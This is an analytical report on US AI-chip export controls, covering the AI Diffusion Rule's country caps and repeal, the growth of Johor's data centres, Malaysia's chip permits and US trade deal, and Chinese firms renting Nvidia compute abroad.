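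BIS set the limits in computing power, not electricity, so each new generation of chips would have reduced the size of the sites they allowed. The 100 MW site in the cost example holds about 29,400 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Those chips would have used up a whole country's allocation if each had a TPP of 26,900, which is only 1.7 times that of an H100, a chip two generations older.

BIS's security requirements for approval covered company ownership, staff vetting, the supply chain, AI-specific cybersecurity and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, both needed approval. In a colocation building, the main applicant would usually have been the tenant, but BIS could ask the landlord for written assurances about matters such as physical security.

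The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and would by default deny licences for exports outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier could still store their own models in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions. An Emirati company could have owned a large cluster without being able to get a copy of an American company's best model to run on it.

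Renting out computing power was a smaller part of the rule. Buyers using the top-tier exception had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent a company from outside the tier enough computing power to train a model above that threshold. BIS placed no new limits on using a finished model over the internet.

### How large a site in Malaysia or India?

Take a US cloud company with universal status that owns computing power equal to a million H100s, including any it is about to install abroad. The size of the fleet is an assumption, chosen to make the sums easy. The most it could have placed in Malaysia is

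1,000,000 × 7% = 70,000 H100s

At 1.4 kW each, these chips need 98 MW, so the company could have built a site almost exactly the size of the 100 MW one in the earlier cost example. At the same time, it could have built two more sites with 70,000 chips each, one in India and one in the UAE. The three sites would have used 21% of its fleet, and it could have placed another 4%, or 40,000 chips, in Saudi Arabia or anywhere else in the middle tier.

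| Total fleet (H100s) | Most in Malaysia or in India | IT capacity there | Most in the whole middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 35,000 | 49 MW | 125,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 98 MW | 250,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 210,000 | 294 MW | 750,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 700,000 | 980 MW | 2,500,000 |

To build a gigawatt campus in Johor or Andhra Pradesh, a company would have needed a total fleet of more than ten million H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips. A company at its limit in Malaysia would have had to install more than 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. The percentage limits thus let US companies expand outside the US and allied countries only as fast as they expanded within them, however cheap the land or power.

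National status might have given a smaller US company a higher limit. BIS wrote that firms from any country except Macau and those in group D:5 could apply for it "with certain limitations". The national limit at the end of 2025 was 100,000 H100s, compared with 70,000 for our company under the 7% rule. If BIS had granted national status on the standard terms, the fixed limit for 2027 would have been higher than the 7% limit for any company with fewer than about 4.6 million H100s.

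A company with neither status could have applied for ordinary licences, but its chips would have counted towards the country's limit of 49,900. A single 70 MW site would have used up that limit.

### The argument over rationing

Training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips. BIS reasoned that if those clusters were mainly in the United States and allied countries, hostile governments would find it harder to steal the models or train their own. The limits on universal operators served this purpose most directly, since they stopped a US company from moving most of its computing power abroad, however secure the foreign sites were. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, said in the bureau's press release that the rule would protect national security while AI spread responsibly around the world.

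An obvious objection to limits by country is that a site's location matters less than who controls it. A US company can refuse a customer at a data centre in Johor as easily as at one in Virginia, and a Chinese company can rent a cluster without being near it. BIS had an answer for model weights, which intruders can steal from wherever they are stored. Its view that this risk varies by country is reasonable, but it did not show that a 7% limit was safe and a 10% limit was not.

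The case for the rule was stronger on diversion. BIS again pointed to Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries, and with a worldwide licence requirement it would have learned who was buying large quantities of chips and where. Under the 2023 rules, a reseller in Malaysia with no known Chinese parent could import thousands of H100s without applying for a licence. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, strongly supported the rule for this reason. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it called the rule essential for competing with China and curbing smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial interest in limiting their computing power.

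The exception for small orders was a weak point because smugglers can set up companies cheaply. Thirty companies, each buying its annual limit of 1,700 H100s, could have imported more in one year than the country allocation allowed in three. But the smugglers would have had to sign false certificates and buy directly from exporters, who had to report all but the smallest shipments. BIS would at least have had a record to investigate, whereas it had much less information about shipments to countries without a licence requirement.

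Rationing also gave the United States something to bargain with. A government could double its country's allocation by promising to protect the chips, and a company could get its own allowance, rising to 320,000 chips, instead of sharing a country's 49,900. BIS said it wanted the low default to push companies to seek approval. This would have worked only while buyers had no good alternative to American chips, and much of the opposition was about whether that would remain true.

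Nvidia had the most direct interest in sales. When the rule came out, Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and put the country's technological lead at risk. How many sales Nvidia would have lost depends on whether it had chips to spare. If demand exceeded supply, a cap on Malaysia would mostly have shifted chips to buyers in other countries. Nvidia would have lost sales once supply caught up with demand, or if customers in uncapped countries could not get electricity for the chips they wanted. The second possibility was plausible, because waits for a grid connection ran to years in many places.

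In February 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, objected that the rule put friendly countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, in a second-class middle tier and limited what American companies could build there. He expected these countries to turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Defenders could answer that most buyers there would never reach a limit and that serious operators could apply for approval. This answers the objection about limits better than the one about status, because India had spent years getting onto favourable US export lists and the rule offered it the same default terms as countries that had made no such effort.

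Critics usually had Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in mind as the alternative supplier, but it had few chips to offer in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single national operator own more than 200,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2026. Kessler's figures are of little use for judging the longer term, when the critics' fear is more plausible because a country that expects American limits to tighten has a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

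On the evidence available in early 2025, the rule's supporters had the better argument about smuggling and Huawei's immediate prospects, but its critics were right that a uniform cap on some 120 countries was crude. BIS could have obtained most of the information it wanted by requiring licences for large purchases, without setting the same cap for India as for Malaysia.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

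The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a formal notice of repeal, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries; critics had raised similar objections. The announcement came on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where American companies announced several AI agreements. Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under the earlier controls, as Just Security notes.

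The promised notice took a year and a half to appear. In its official agenda for spring 2025, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule, and in February 2026 it sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported. In the meantime the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations. As written, they required a Malaysian company to obtain a licence for its chips after 15 May 2025. BIS had said in a press release that it would not enforce this requirement, and buyers and their lenders had to rely on that statement.

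Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether a press release was enough, and in November 2025 she asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect. According to Pillsbury, companies must decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

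A drafting change caused the more serious confusion. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test from one section of the regulations to another. Once BIS set the Diffusion Rule aside, exporters asked whether the older test still applied. BIS did not remind them that it did until 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

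By then, some buyers may have acted on the opposite reading. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, through their subsidiaries without licences. An exporter that relied on the wrong reading could have broken the law even though nobody was enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

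BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also confirmed that the bureau had never enforced the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the tiers, the country allocations, several licence exceptions and the export category for model weights.

Some advanced AI models remained under export controls after that category ended, because the Commerce Department had separately restricted them by letter in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter treated even access over the internet as a controlled release, which the Diffusion Rule had not done.

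Two parts of the rule survived, as Morrison Foerster notes in its alert on the repeal. One is an exception for manufacturing. In its 2025 form, it let exporters send chips without a licence to private companies that develop, produce or store them, if neither the company nor its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country. It covered factories that assemble servers but not data centres that train models. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which does not by itself make a licence necessary everywhere.

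The repeal restored the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which included neither India nor Malaysia. Indian buyers therefore again faced no country-wide licence requirement, even on paper. But the same document placed Malaysia under a new licence requirement, and this time BIS intended to enforce it.

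## Malaysia: how Johor became a data-centre hub

Johor had 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW and was the third-largest market in Asia-Pacific after Tokyo and Singapore, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank cited in Mustaffa's *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (2026). Nearly all of this growth came while Malaysian buyers could import advanced AI chips without a US licence. It also followed a decision by Singapore, the region's established hub, to stop approving new data centres. Either could explain much of the growth, and separating their effects requires comparison with other places.

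### Growth in figures

| Date | Operating IT capacity in Johor | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | Knight Frank |
| 2023 | 94 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
| 2024 | 397 MW | Knight Frank |
| Second half of 2025 | about 900 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | Both |

The Cushman & Wakefield counts come from *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). The 2024 figure comes from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia. A Reuters report gives Knight Frank's figure for the same date as 369.9 MW, but this probably has two digits swapped, since AMRO's national total adds up only with 396.9 MW.

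Cushman & Wakefield reports that Johor had 602 MW under construction in the first half of 2026, up from 315 MW half a year earlier, and another 2,486 MW in planning. The firm counts a project as planned once an operator has committed to it and announced it. Knight Frank puts the pipeline at 8,542 MW, according to EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026). Knight Frank's figure is presumably higher because it includes projects at an earlier stage. The capacity under construction is the safest guide to what will open in the next two years.

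Malaysia as a whole had 1,039 MW under construction, or 44% of the South-East Asian total of 2,382 MW. Thailand had 859 MW. In September 2025 the consultancy DC Byte had put Malaysia's share at more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main growth markets, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. The two firms cover different sets of countries, which may explain part of the fall, but Thailand has become a serious competitor.

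Data centres have attracted nearly US$100 billion of investment to Malaysia since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects. These 86 projects made up 35.2% of all investment approved in that period, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

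Approved investment is what companies say they will spend, and much of it may never arrive. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 MW. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reports that the energy ministry expects the entire country to need less than that in 2027, 22,500 MW. The government forecasts a much lower maximum demand for the sector, 8,390 MW by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026).

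### Why companies chose Johor

Singapore ran short of land, water and electricity after a decade of building data centres, and it allowed no new ones between 2019 and 2022. Johor gained US$35 billion of investment from this moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Demand continued to spill over into Johor after the moratorium ended because Singapore allowed only a little new capacity. In 2024 its government offered 300 MW "in the near term", less than a third of what Johor has added since 2023. AMRO thinks Singapore's sustainability conditions may suit some smaller operators but make little economic sense for hyperscalers.

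Companies that wanted to be in Singapore could get much of the same benefit in Johor. Singapore has a dense network of undersea cables, and a site just over the border can connect to them cheaply and with little delay. Engineers in Singapore can also reach a Johor data centre to make repairs. In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore agreed to set up a special economic zone to ease cross-border business.

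In 2024 Johor's 12 data centres had a combined capacity of 397 MW, while the 37 in the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur, had 107 MW. The Klang Valley had a head start, because Malaysia had developed a technology district there in the 1990s. Both regions had the same national tax incentives and the same treatment under US export law, so national policy and US law cannot explain Johor's lead. Johor's nearness to Singapore can explain it, and the availability of large sites probably helped.

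Land in Johor is cheap by Singapore's standards, but it is a small part of a data centre's cost. In the second quarter of 2026, data-centre developers bought three sites there, each of 50 to 65 acres, for $71 million to $98 million apiece. Even if such a site held only 100 MW, the land would cost less than a tenth as much as the building, which would cost $1.14 billion on the KPMG figures used earlier. The availability of large plots in Johor matters more than their price, because Singapore has few single plots of 50 acres to spare.

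Spare electricity was a stronger advantage for Malaysia than cheap electricity. The evidence on price only partly supports the country's reputation for cheap power. AMRO found that its average tariff in 2024 was the lowest among five large South-East Asian economies, but KPMG's price for Johor was the highest of the four sites compared earlier. In 2024 the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, projected a reserve margin (the generating capacity left over at peak demand) of 28% to 36% up to 2030. The International Energy Agency recommends 20% to 35%. A company looking for 100 MW quickly could get it in Johor when it could not in Singapore. W.Media's *Malaysia and India top growth as power availability redraws data center footprint* reports that the property firm CBRE sees the same pattern across Asia, with growth moving away from established markets to places where power is available.

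Malaysia also offers generous tax incentives. Under its main scheme, a new data-centre company can either deduct 60% or 100% of its capital spending from taxable income or pay a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%. The percentage depends on conditions such as local hiring and green technology. A second scheme can exempt a company from import duties, which is valuable when most of the equipment comes from abroad. These incentives helped Malaysia compete with other countries, but investors could also claim them in the Klang Valley. AMRO also credits Malaysia with clearer rules than its neighbours. In Indonesia, investors must deal with several agencies, and delays in securing tax exemptions deter some of them.

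Johor drew customers from both the United States and China, with investments from Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba. Google plans to spend US$15 billion in Malaysia. AMRO lists Malaysia's neutrality among the country's attractions. In 2021, a year before the first US chip controls, the Chinese government published a three-year plan that encouraged its data-centre companies to expand abroad, so some Chinese demand would have reached Johor even without the controls.

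### What the missing licence requirement added

Being free of the 2023 US licence requirement did not create demand for data centres on its own. The requirement did not apply to Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, yet in mid-2026, 23.3% of colocation space in Bangkok and 20.5% in Jakarta was vacant, compared with 0.7% in Johor. Vietnam was subject to the requirement, but AMRO describes its investment rules as fragmented, so a comparison could not isolate the effect of the licence.

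Johor grew from 10 MW to 94 MW before November 2023, when the rule that gave it a legal advantage over the Gulf and Vietnam took effect, so the advantage played no part in that growth. More than nine-tenths of the capacity running in 2026 opened after the rule took effect, but it is harder to tell how much of this the rule caused. In the same years, demand for AI computing rose sharply everywhere, and companies were finishing projects they had started during Singapore's moratorium.

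The lack of a licence requirement probably mattered most for Chinese tenants, because Johor operators with no Chinese parent could buy chips freely and rent them to Chinese companies. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is one person's account, but it suggests how large Chinese demand may have been. The American cloud companies depended less on the exemption, because they could expect approval for sites in countries where licences were required, though they would have had to wait for it.

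Slow licensing would have made Johor less attractive. It was the most expensive of the four sites compared earlier, so speed was one of its main advantages.

On this evidence, the boom began in Johor because of Singapore's limits and Johor's position next to it, and it could grow so large because Johor had spare power and land. The lack of a licence requirement seems to have been a secondary reason for building there. It had more influence on how quickly operators could fill their buildings with AI chips and on how many of their customers were Chinese. A firmer answer would need a count of the AI chips in Johor by tenant, which nobody has published.

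### Operators and owners

In most of these projects one company owns the building and others use it.

| Operator | Owner or home country | Activity in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne | Based in Singapore; separated from GDS Holdings of China in January 2025 | Campus in operation since about 2023; bought 65 more acres in 2026 |
| Bridge Data Centres | Backed by Bain Capital, a US investment firm | Says that solar energy supplies more than half of its power |
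| TM Nxera | Joint venture of Telekom Malaysia and a unit of Singapore's Singtel | 64 MW site in Iskandar Puteri |
| AirTrunk | Australia | Plans 280 MW of new capacity |
| Digital Edge | Singapore | Bought 50 acres in 2026 |
| ZDATA | China | Says that it uses only treated wastewater |
| NTT | Japan | Plans closed-circuit cooling to save water |

US rules can affect who owns a data centre even when they do not determine where it is built, as DayOne's history shows. DayOne began as the Singapore-based subsidiary through which GDS, one of China's largest data-centre companies, built the Johor campus. GDS then reduced its stake and made DayOne independent. DayOne's chief executive, Jamie Khoo, said that the two companies had always planned to separate because they work under different regulatory regimes. Lee Ting Han, a Johor official who helps to coordinate data-centre development, thought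 that Chinese firms were rebranding to attract a wider range of clients as trade tension grew. Separation also had a legal benefit, because the US headquarters test applies to any business whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

### Power, water and the vetting committee

The spare electricity that attracted the industry is running out. Johor's new data centres will need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, according to a forecast by the research firm BMI reported in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply, up from 6% in 2026, and more than 90% of the extra power BMI expects the peninsula to generate over the period. At full load and with the cooling overhead assumed earlier, 30 TWh would run about 2,600 MW of servers, less than Cushman & Wakefield's pipeline for the state.

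BMI thinks grid connections could be a tighter limit than power stations. Tenaga Nasional plans to spend RM43 billion on the grid, but large projects usually take five to ten years. Natazha Harris, who heads the state agency Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that the power and water utilities had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035. But if operators commit to buying power for only a few years, the country may struggle to recover the cost of plants and lines built ahead of demand, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system*.

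Electricity has also become more expensive. AMRO estimates that a tariff revision in July 2025 could raise data centres' power bills by 10% to 14%. At KPMG's price and the consumption assumed earlier, a 50 MW site would pay roughly RM315 million a year for power, so the increase would be about RM30 million to RM45 million. Knight Frank gives a much higher figure, saying that higher electricity and water tariffs add as much as RM120 million a year to the power costs of a site that size. This may describe a worst case.

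Water is a problem mainly because data centres cluster together. AMRO estimates that they need 4.2 million litres a day for every 100 MW, as much as 10,000 people use. At that rate, the data centres now running in Johor would use about 47 million litres a day. In late 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre that would have needed up to 50 million litres a day.

Johor began vetting projects through a special committee in 2024. The committee rejected about 30% of the applications submitted between June and October that year, mostly because the applicants had not shown that they would use water and energy sustainably. Lee, the state official, said in 2025 that the approval rate had since risen as applicants learned what the committee wanted. Developers must now show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects some of it to be renewable. Cushman & Wakefield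 expects the stricter standards to slow approvals, but there is little sign yet that they have held back building, since capacity under construction nearly doubled in the first half of 2026.

### Jobs, neighbours and the government's reply

A typical data centre employs only 30 to 50 permanent staff once it opens. The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other* (2026) values Malaysia's 117 approved projects at RM385.7 billion. If each employed that many people, the country would gain between 3,500 and 5,900 permanent jobs, or one for every RM66 million to RM110 million invested. Counting builders and outside contractors would raise the total, perhaps by a lot.

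AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from building and equipping a data centre stays in Malaysia, because the servers, generators and cooling systems are largely imported. The share is about 70% for running costs, mainly rent and utilities. Malaysia therefore gains more from a data centre that operates for many years than from the construction boom, which makes the electricity supply even more important.

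People who live near the sites have complained about dust, noise and pylons. Protests against a data-centre complex in Johor in 2026 were the first of their kind in Malaysia. A finance manager in a new housing estate in Iskandar Puteri told Mustaffa that she had put her home up for sale after work began on the TM Nxera site and transmission towers went up nearby. She had received two enquiries in six months, though the data centre may not be the only reason for the low interest, because Johor already had more unsold homes than any other state. In Selangor, the state that surrounds Kuala Lumpur, the opposition Socialist Party criticised a RM1.75 billion project and accused the authorities of putting corporations before communities.

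The federal government has responded mainly through electricity policy. It has moved to separate data centres' power needs from those of other industries and plans a separate wholesale market for large users. *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports an assurance that the country will have enough power for the next two years. That is a short period for an industry whose buildings last fifteen years or more. Officials have also said that Malaysia must fill a 9 GW gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

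Selangor now requires data-centre projects to have 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Ng Sze Han, the state's executive councillor for investment, acknowledged that such projects have brought "limited spillover to the local economy".

### American pressure and Malaysia's permit

In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. American officials suspected that many of the chips were going on to China. They wanted Malaysia to make sure servers reached the data centres named in the paperwork and did not "suddenly move to another ship", as The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* quoted him. He promised tighter rules and set up a task force with the digital minister, but warned that enforcement was harder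 than it sounded.

A fraud case in Singapore had made the question urgent. Prosecutors there had charged three men over US$390 million of server sales. The sellers had declared that the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, were bound for Malaysia. Tengku Zafrul said investigators had found no evidence that the chips ever reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. He also said nobody had broken the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, Malaysia's main law controlling exports of arms and goods with military uses. Malaysia had promised to monitor the trade in AI chips, but they were not on the Act's list of controlled items.

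On 4 July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to both countries. Officials planned to issue it together with the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Malay Mail (2025). The draft would let US-based companies keep supplying chips without special permission for several months, The Decoder reported in *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. Washington did not publish such a rule until November 2026.

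Any developer or lender in Johor could have known from July 2025 that the exemption might end, but construction accelerated. Investors may have doubted that Washington would act, or hurried to install chips before it did. The acceleration would also make sense if most of them had come to Johor for other reasons.

Malaysia responded to the reports within ten days. On 14 July its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, trans-shipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would immediately need a permit and would have to give the government at least 30 days' notice. Malaysia was then negotiating over a 25% US tariff due on 1 August, and some observers saw the permit requirement as a concession, according to W.Media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips* (2025).

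The directive was narrower than the announcement. Lawyers at the Malaysian firm Wong & Partners, who analysed it for W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* (2025), read it as requiring an exporter to notify the ministry only if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone may use the chips for a restricted activity, meaning one connected with weapons of mass destruction. For example, a reseller in Johor that wanted to send 500 servers to a company in Shenzhen that trains chatbots would need a permit under the announcement, but could argue that the text of the directive does not require one, provided that it had checked its customer and kept records of the check. The ministry promised further guidance on the point.

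The directive also did not explicitly cover imports into Malaysia or chips already installed in its data centres. A Chinese-owned operator could bring in American chips for use in Johor without breaching it, although the seller would still have needed a US licence. It was unclear whether the directive covered renting chips to users abroad. The lawyers thought that cloud services for foreign customers "could trigger regulatory scrutiny", but the ministry had designed the measure for goods that leave the country, and rented chips stay in Malaysia. The directive would have done little to settle the questions that later arose about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

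The directive's strongest requirement relied on American law. Permit applicants had to include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated, so an exporter without US approval could not get a Malaysian permit, at least where the directive applied.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia promised much more in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (White House, 2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. Article 5.2 commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" the controls by supplying what American companies may not. It agreed to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and to explore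 a way to screen foreign investment for security risks.

Under the article, Malaysia is to act through its own regulatory process, with no deadline. It is unclear whether "in force" covers only the controls that existed at signing or also those that Washington adds later. The difference matters greatly to Malaysia, which was not under a licence requirement at the time. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls, but it has no duty to do so.

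The agreement's legal status has been uncertain for most of its existence. It takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that their domestic procedures are complete, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not yet done so when the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Those tariffs had been Malaysia's main reason to bargain. In March Johari, who had succeeded Tengku Zafrul, called the agreement "null and void". The Statesman's *A deal under doubt* reports that his ministry said hours later that he had misspoken. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that US officials maintained that such agreements remained valid.

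Either side can end the agreement with 180 days' written notice. Neither had done so by 19 March 2026, when RANE published *Malaysia, U.S.: Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). In July Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The signed export-control clause therefore does not yet appear to bind Malaysia in law.

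Malaysia still relies on the agreement when it is useful. On 1 December 2026, Johari told parliament that US tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, and noted that the agreement had set a 19% ceiling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). He wanted Washington to take Malaysia's commitments into account. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had imposed a chip licence requirement on the country despite those commitments.

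## Chinese firms' rented computing and the Megaspeed investigation

The United States had two complaints about data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. Chinese companies were renting advanced American chips there, which was legal until November 2026, and some chips may have been shipped on to China, which was illegal without a licence. A single company can both rent out chips and ship them to China. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, is one of many South-East Asian cloud firms that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese clients, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

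### Using chips that a company could not import

Before November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy servers without a US licence and rent them to a Chinese AI company, because BIS did not regard computing sold over a network as an export. The Chinese company could send its training data to Johor and download the trained model without any chip reaching China. The law was less clear if the Malaysian company had bought the servers specifically for that customer.

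A data-centre executive in Singapore, quoted by TechSpot, called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and had to comply with export rules. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, are among those that have moved AI training offshore.

The Malaysian company would have been diverting servers if it had resold some of them to a buyer in Shenzhen without a licence. Under the headquarters test, the original sale would also have needed a licence if the company's ultimate parent had been Chinese, even if every server stayed in Johor. An inspector who finds all the servers in place must therefore also check who owns the company.

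The guidance BIS issued on 31 May 2026 about sales to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries restated this test without changing the law. It did not stop Chinese firms from renting and, if anything, gave any that had been buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary a reason to rent from an unrelated operator instead.

BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to export licences. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the bureau had historically not used this power, although the Gulf licences did limit Chinese access. It suggests that Washington may have had strategic reasons, because rentals let the government observe what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved American cloud companies' market share, and could be cut off later as a threat. BIS has little control over rentals inside the United States, because selling chips there to a foreign company's American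 subsidiary is not an export.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Chinese customers seem to have expected a clampdown. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 12 November, in which three unnamed people said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity and that other companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it. The US remote-access rule took effect a week after the Reuters report.

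### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies rent computing abroad largely because they cannot get enough advanced chips at home. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. US production is estimated at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000.

It is much harder to estimate how much computing Chinese firms rent, because cloud companies do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by the number of H100s it could replace. The analysis starts from Epoch AI data showing that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It then allows for what American AI labs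 rent and estimates how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using.

The upper figure is a maximum rather than a likely value. It would mean that Chinese companies were using 45% of all the advanced AI computing sold worldwide since 2022. At the 1.4 kW per H100 assumed earlier, it would also require 12,600 MW of IT capacity, more than 11 times what Johor had in mid-2026. The lower figure would require about 940 MW, or 85% of Johor's capacity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real requirement would be smaller in both cases, but a large part of this renting probably still takes place outside Johor.

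ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count the chips that China has obtained through each route. Including remote access, it estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If that is right, Chinese firms cannot be renting 9 million. But the total combines the errors in the estimates for each route, and smuggling and renting are the hardest routes to observe. A companion article by Nick Corvino instead infers the total from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. This avoids counting chips, but the result depends on assumptions about how efficiently the companies use them.

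An unconfirmed estimate attributed to the Institute for Progress puts rented computing at 23% of China's total in 2026, but it is unclear whether that total means all the computing available to China or only what it added that year. If it means all available computing, 23% of ChinaTalk's central estimate is about 640,000 H100-equivalents, close to the lower bound for rentals. This is weak support, because the same percentage gives 410,000 to 1.1 million across ChinaTalk's full range, and no one has checked either calculation against rental records. Several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of China's computing, is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be well above it.

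### Who could identify the final customer

The estimates are so poor partly because no company sees the whole chain. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells complete machines to a cloud operator. The operator often installs them in space leased from a colocation company, then rents them over a network to customers, including Chinese companies.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
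|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server makers and distributors buy its chips | Where each finished server ends up |
| Server maker | The delivery address and the end user named by the buyer | Whether the buyer told the truth |
| Cloud operator | Who signs the rental contract and pays | Who is behind the customer, and what it runs |
| Building owner | Its tenant and how much power the tenant uses | Who uses the servers over the network |
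| Final customer | Its own owners and purposes | How the operator obtained the chips |

Server makers depend heavily on what buyers tell them, and the server-fraud case in Singapore shows how that can fail. An anonymous tip-off started the case, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026. They charged four companies in July, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Three of the companies belong to the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, their officers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a group company would be the end user of the servers they were buying.

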